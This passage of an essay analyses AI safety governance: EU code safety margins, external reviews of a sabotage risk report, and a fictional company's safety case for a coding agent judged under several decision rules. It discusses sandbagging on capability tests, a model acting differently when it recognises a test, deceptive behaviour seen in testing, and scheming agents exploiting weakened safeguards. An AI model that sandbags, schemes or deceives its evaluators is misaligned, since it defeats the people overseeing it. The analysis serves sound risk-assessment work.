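| Google DeepMind's framework | Early warnings prompt safeguards; a governance body must approve the case once the model reaches a critical level | Blocking until the body is satisfied |

### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about uncertainty than any of these policies. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over AI.

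A signatory must first decide how to judge whether each risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers, mostly based on what a model can do, and explains why a model below a particular tier would be acceptable. It then assesses the model with a safety margin that must allow for tests that miss some of what the model can do, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that people may get around. The signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with this margin included.

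Suppose the developer of the cyber model decides that the risk is acceptable if novices using the model can solve fewer than 40% of a set of exercises. In tests they solve 32%, but users of the developer's past models eventually got results about 30% better than its testers did. Allowing for this raises the result to 41.6%, so the model fails. The developer then has to improve the safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back.

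A margin does not help if the model was sandbagging, that is, deliberately failing the exercises. The true figure might then be 90%, and no reasonable margin added to 32% would cover that. The developer would need separate evidence against sandbagging before it could sensibly choose a margin.

Signatories also have to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for proceeding. It includes the safety margins, how the developer made the decision, and the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are much like the trigger for reopening an accepted doubt, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's main policy requires the developer to state them as directly.

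The developer still chooses the tiers and the size of the margin, so it could formally comply with the code by making lenient choices. But it has to commit to those choices before seeing a particular result, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit a finished model. The AI Office can also ask for more information, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law with fines.

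OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company plans to meet the European and Californian rules. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally. For the risk that a model will get around human oversight, it sometimes applies to internal models too. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers who want to know what a developer must do about an open doubt therefore have to consult more than its best-known safety policy.

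### What outsiders made of it

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and shortly afterwards published a report on whether the model might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team could read the parts the company had removed from the public version. The company concluded that the risk was small but not negligible. But *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, 2026) reported some worrying test results, including that the model seemed more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue one narrow goal above all else.

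In its 12 March review of the sabotage report, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found parts of the argument weaker than the company did, including those that relied on a model behaving normally when it might recognise a test. The agreement is reassuring about the decision, but METR and Anthropic can accept the same conclusion for different reasons, so METR's doubts about the argument remain open.

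The review came about five weeks after the launch, so it could influence whether Anthropic kept the model available and how it assessed the next one, but not the decision to launch. Anthropic plans to move towards finishing external reviews before its board sees a Risk Report. That would be an improvement, though the reviews might still come after deployment.

What reviewers can conclude also depends on how much private evidence they can see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where this private evidence had affected its conclusions. Google DeepMind's reviewers had little such access, so they often could not tell whether the company had better evidence than it had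 shared.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues more broadly that developers' emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. In the standard process, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses a particular risk. It then reduces the risk until the criteria are met. The European code follows this order more closely than Anthropic's version 3.4, under which the company can judge whether benefits justify a risk after estimating how large the risk is.

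The paper distinguishes problems that science has not solved from conflicts with established methods and from failures to carry out accepted methods. The distinction helps with assigning blame. Nobody has a reliable way to rule out sandbagging, so a developer cannot resolve that doubt simply by being more diligent. But the missing filters on contractors' conversations were a failure to carry out an accepted safeguard, and competition or scientific uncertainty is a poor excuse for it.

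### Can competing companies meet a high standard?

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that AI companies were unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very capable AI arrived within about four years. Such a case would have to convince independent experts that the risk was very low. Greenblatt thought this would require scientific advances or long delays, and that a company under competitive pressure would probably not pause long enough on its own. Greenblatt therefore argued that safety researchers should also work on easier measures that reduce the risk without proving it is low.

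The prediction that companies will deploy despite remaining doubts does not imply that they may deploy whatever they like. Someone who accepts it could conclude that governments should block deployment, since voluntary restraint will not be enough. But if a company is going to deploy anyway, a measure that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 3% is well worth having, though it would be a mistake to call the remaining 3% risk safe.

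Recent events count partly against the prediction. OpenAI stopped some training and accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, and Anthropic paused general release without waiting for a law, so companies will evidently give up something to resolve a doubt. But OpenAI's pause on its latest models lasted two weeks, and a high-assurance case might need years. These decisions are therefore better evidence that companies will accept short pauses than that they would wait for a convincing safety case.

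OpenAI has since proposed that every developer be required to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough.

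Shared rules would help if competition is the main obstacle, because each company could wait without falling behind. They would help less if nobody knows how to write the safety case, and OpenAI's own account of why AI safety cases are difficult is mostly about this lack of knowledge. In that case, a common threshold would give researchers time to work on the missing science, but regulators would still have to decide what to do if the research wasn't finished in time. OpenAI's proposal does not settle what the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

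## One list of open defeaters judged by each rule

In an August 2026 study, Barrett and colleagues listed 18 defeaters in a safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for its robots. They spent 12 weeks on the example, mainly to test a method for checking that decision-makers understand what they are approving. The safety case is a draft, and much of its evidence doesn't exist yet. That makes the list a useful test of the rules, because a real company might have to decide with a similar one.

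### The decision at RobotCorp

RobotCorp's robots work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology labs. Its chief executive wants to use an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software faster and more cheaply. The company already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, so the new one covers only what changes when an AI writes the code.

The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

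The claim covers updates to the agent during the three months, but only if RobotCorp checks them. If the model version, the software around the model or the agent's permissions change, RobotCorp has to revalidate the agent before it can merge code into the product again. Until then, the agent can only propose changes.

Half of the 1 in 10,000 allowance is for harm caused by malicious people, a quarter for mistakes and a quarter for scheming by the agent. Barrett and colleagues developed only the argument about scheming and left the rest to safety cases outside their project.

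For product code, that argument has three parts: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, physical limits on the robots prevent harm from bad code, and checks catch bad code before anyone merges it. The first part comes from Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which assumed Google's own oversight, but RobotCorp would be buying the model without it. RobotCorp's limit on losses is also one hundredth of the $1 billion that outside reviewers assumed for that case. Barrett and colleagues expect to drop the first part from future versions.

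### The 18 defeaters

Grouped by the study's own categories, the defeaters look like this:

| What the defeater concerns | High | Moderate | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent is able to scheme | 3 | 7 | 1 structural |
| Oversight and other controls | 2 | 1 | 1 low |
| The top claim and the scope of the case | 1 | 2 | None |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 2 |

One of the six high ratings applies only to the argument that the agent cannot scheme. The low-rated defeater challenges an assumption that the team has since replaced, which leaves 17 open. Four of these show how different the doubts are:

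- **An undefined term (moderate).** The case says the agent lacks "basic situational awareness" but doesn't define this precisely enough for anyone to know what would prove or disprove it. Testers could therefore design tests to get the answer they want. A better definition would fix this.
- **A target with no derivation (moderate).** Nobody has explained why the limit is 1 in 10,000, or assessed how confident RobotCorp can be of meeting it.
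- **Safeguards that might share a failure (high).** The oversight argument works only if whatever defeats one safeguard does not also defeat the others. Nobody has yet gathered the evidence for this.
- **Staff behaviour that may change with use (high).** Employees who work with the agent for months may start to behave differently in ways nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues say that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve this doubt.

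Gohar and colleagues describe a defeater's severity as its potential risk to the argument. Several of RobotCorp's ratings make sense only under that definition, though the ratings are easy to misread as estimates of danger. For example, one high-rated doubt is that two claims about the agent's abilities depend on the same kind of test. This badly damages the argument that the agent cannot scheme, but it would pose little danger to anyone if RobotCorp stopped relying on that argument.

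### What Barrett and colleagues decided

Barrett and colleagues hold that an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or a better argument, and is not evidence that the case will fail. They also judged the case too immature for an assessment of residual risk, so they accepted none of the doubts as residual.

Instead, they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for the controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. RobotCorp's head of product development makes this new decision. RobotCorp can stop the work at any time, and the agent writes no product code in the meantime.

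This was a sensible change, but Barrett and colleagues point out that, for the new decision, nobody compared the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, or considered the cost of safeguards that stop the robots needlessly. One team member also worried that RobotCorp might face an endless series of similar interim decisions. If tests of AI have fundamental limits, somebody will eventually have to decide whether to deploy while the doubts remain.

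### Applying the rules to the full list

The study does not compare decision rules. The verdicts from here on are a separate analysis of its table, and the sums of money are invented.

| Rule | Verdict on deployment | Doubts that decide it | Information still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every credible doubt | No | Any open one, but staff behaviour is the hardest to close | Answers to all of them, and the two missing safety cases |
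| Accept recorded residual doubt | No | The high-rated ones and the target | A risk estimate for each doubt, and someone to sign |
| Weigh expected harm | Investigate first | Whether oversight works | Benefits, losses and the chance that oversight fails |
| Approve with conditions | Only for code that never reaches a customer's robot | Shared failures, and code already shipped | Proof that the limits hold |
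| Block as a precaution | No, but research may continue | Shared failures | A credible account of how staff behaviour could lead to harm |
| Sort by stage | Not yet | The target first, then the controls | A stage by which to close each doubt |

Under the strict rule, RobotCorp could remove 11 of the 17 open doubts by deleting the argument that the agent cannot scheme. This is legitimate only if the physical limits and the code checks are enough by themselves, which Barrett and colleagues have not yet shown. Six doubts would remain, including the one about staff behaviour, which evidence cannot resolve. If its high rating means that the risk is above the threshold for concern, nobody may accept that doubt as residual either, and RobotCorp would have to redesign the system so that staff behaviour matters less, for example by adding hardware limits that protect people even if staff review the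 code carelessly.

Even an empty table would not be enough, because the project did not produce the safety cases for malice and mistakes, on which three-quarters of the allowance depends. The table also omits doubts found in the written argument, such as whether each possible harm belongs to only one branch.

**Recorded residual doubt.** This rule also blocks deployment, because nobody has estimated the risk from any of the doubts. RobotCorp would need to estimate a likelihood and a worst consequence for each. Gohar and colleagues would also have RobotCorp record the assumptions behind each judgment, so that reviewers know when to reconsider that judgment. For the doubt about shared failures, the main assumption is that the checking tools miss different defects, and RobotCorp plans to measure whether they do.

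The person signing would also have to understand what they were accepting. The study has a register where the decision-maker records anything they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they have to resolve the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or not decide. In the register, the derivation of the 1 in 10,000 target is marked as understood "not at all" and as something the decision depends on.

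**Expected harm.** Suppose the agent saves RobotCorp $200,000 a quarter and an unacceptable harm costs $50 million. The chance of such a harm is 1 in 10,000 a quarter if oversight works and 1 in 100 if it doesn't. RobotCorp can deploy now, or spend a quarter and $100,000 finding out whether oversight works and deploy only if it does. Over the first year, the expected values in thousands of dollars are:

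| Chance that oversight does not work | Never deploy | Deploy now | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −210 | 193 |
| 20% | 0 | 384 | 368 |
| 5% | 0 | 681 | 456 |

With so little evidence about the controls, 50% is a reasonable starting point, and RobotCorp should investigate, which agrees with the study's interim decision. At 50%, the investigation is worth at most about $290,000, so RobotCorp should spend no more than that on it.

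The undefined term doesn't affect this calculation, because the figures don't depend on the agent being unable to scheme, but the doubts about oversight affect it a lot. At 20%, deploying now comes out slightly ahead, even though the average risk is then about 21 times RobotCorp's target. Anyone using this rule should therefore compare only the options whose risk is below the target. Otherwise a modest saving could justify a risk to workers that the company has said it will not accept.

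**Conditions on use.** RobotCorp could let the agent write code only for simulators or for test robots that nobody works beside. Most of the doubts would then matter much less, because mistakes could not reach a customer's factory. Monitoring is a weak safeguard for shipped products, because suspending the agent does not remove its code from robots already sold, and that code may fail years later. The plan is to audit those products and recall them if necessary, but one team member was unsure whether this would work at scale.

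Limits on use can also create doubts. Barrett and colleagues started with general use across the company, then narrowed it to product developers and barred safety and cybersecurity staff from using the agent. The ban created a new moderate defeater, that someone might break it without anyone noticing. The ban is currently only a policy, and a technical block would be a much better condition.

The revalidation rule has a gap too. The team member who was unsure about recalls noted that the agent could become more capable as it builds up context about the codebase, without any change that would trigger a new check. An approval that expires after three months, or after a set amount of code, would at least limit how long this could continue.

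**Precaution.** A defect in a robot's software could plausibly kill someone, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is. RobotCorp also loses little by waiting, since it could improve productivity with training, outsourcing or better conventional tools. These conditions favor a temporary block. Human-written code can kill people too, so the rule has to hold it to the same standard, but RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for that code.

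The doubt about staff behaviour matters less here than its high rating suggests, because "unforeseeable" changes are not a credible route to harm until somebody describes how they could cause it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* offers a starting point: an organisation that relies too much on AI may let its safeguards weaken, and a later model may exploit the weakened safeguards.

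**Sorting by stage.** Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would probably not offer RobotCorp full acceptance yet. According to its *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), a designer with only a conceptual design can have it checked for "showstoppers" and receive a statement, but not a design acceptance. ONR also avoids assessing designs so immature that ONR might become part of the design process.

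For RobotCorp, the stages might be:

1. Before paying for the controls, derive the target, because it determines how good the controls have to be.
2. Before the agent's code enters any product, close the doubts about the controls and enforce the ban on excluded staff.
3. During use, check for changes in staff behaviour before each three-month renewal.

The third stage is the difficult one because ONR lets a doubt wait for later evidence only if the case is already sufficient without that evidence. RobotCorp would first have to show that the physical limits protect people even if reviewers become careless.

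Anyone who passes a doubt on also has to tell the next organisation about it. The Environment Agency's *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design AR01* describes recording commitments, design requirements and assumptions so that the future operator knows about them. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same by stating the conditions under which a model's safety claim holds and what the customer has to do. With such a document, RobotCorp would have known from the start that Google DeepMind's claim depended on Google's oversight.

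### If only the moderate defeaters remained

Now suppose RobotCorp has closed all six high-rated defeaters and the structural one, has redesigned the system to deal with staff behaviour, and has sound safety cases for malice and mistakes. The ten moderate defeaters remain. The study does not include this variation either.

Seven of the ten concern the agent's ability to scheme, so they disappear if RobotCorp deletes that argument and can manage without it. The other three are the unexplained target, the ban on excluded staff, and a planned code check that has no precedent, so that nobody knows how well it ought to perform. The rules now disagree:

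| Rule | Verdict with ten moderate defeaters |
|---|---|
| Answer every credible doubt | Still no, but only three doubts need new work |
| Accept recorded residual doubt | Yes, once someone justifies the target and finds the other risks small enough |
| Weigh expected harm | Yes, deploy now |
| Approve with conditions | Yes, with a technical block on excluded staff and a limited first release |
| Block as a precaution | Depends on the version |
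| Sort by stage | Derive the target, then run a trial before allowing the agent to merge code |

The strict rule and the rule for residual doubt lead to the same verdict on the full list, but they treat the untried code check differently. The strict rule requires RobotCorp to show that the check works or build a case that doesn't need it, while under the rule for residual doubt a manager could accept the doubt if the remaining safeguards kept the risk small.

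Counting closed defeaters would not help the manager much. The score changes from 8|18 to 4|7 when RobotCorp deletes the argument about scheming, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method also does not define how much confidence should rise when someone resolves a doubt.

The expected-harm calculation changes most. If closing the serious doubts cuts oversight's chance of failure to 5%, deploying now is worth about $225,000 more than investigating first. But the average risk is still about six times the target. To deploy on this basis, RobotCorp would have to stop treating the target as a ceiling, and it should not do that before checking whether the target is right.

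The result under the precautionary rule depends on how much proof the rule demands. A weak version would allow deployment with cost-effective safeguards, because the remaining doubts do not by themselves show a likely route to a death. A strong version would require RobotCorp to prove that the agent is safe enough, which is hard when nobody can explain the safety target.

The unexplained target therefore causes much of the disagreement, despite its moderate rating. RobotCorp cannot tell whether the other risks are small enough until it knows how much risk is acceptable. If it renewed the approval every quarter for five years, a 1 in 10,000 risk each time would add up to about 1 in 500, which may or may not be tolerable for people who work beside the robots. The draft also assigns the entire scheming allowance, 1 in 40,000, to harm through product code. This leaves nothing for harm the agent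 might cause by acting directly on RobotCorp's own systems, for which the study has not yet set an allowance.

RobotCorp should settle the target first, because this needs no access to the agent and no new safeguards. If 1 in 10,000 is too lax, controls that looked good enough would need more work. If it is stricter than necessary, RobotCorp could accept some of the remaining doubts more easily, but it should explain the new figure before anyone uses it to approve the agent.
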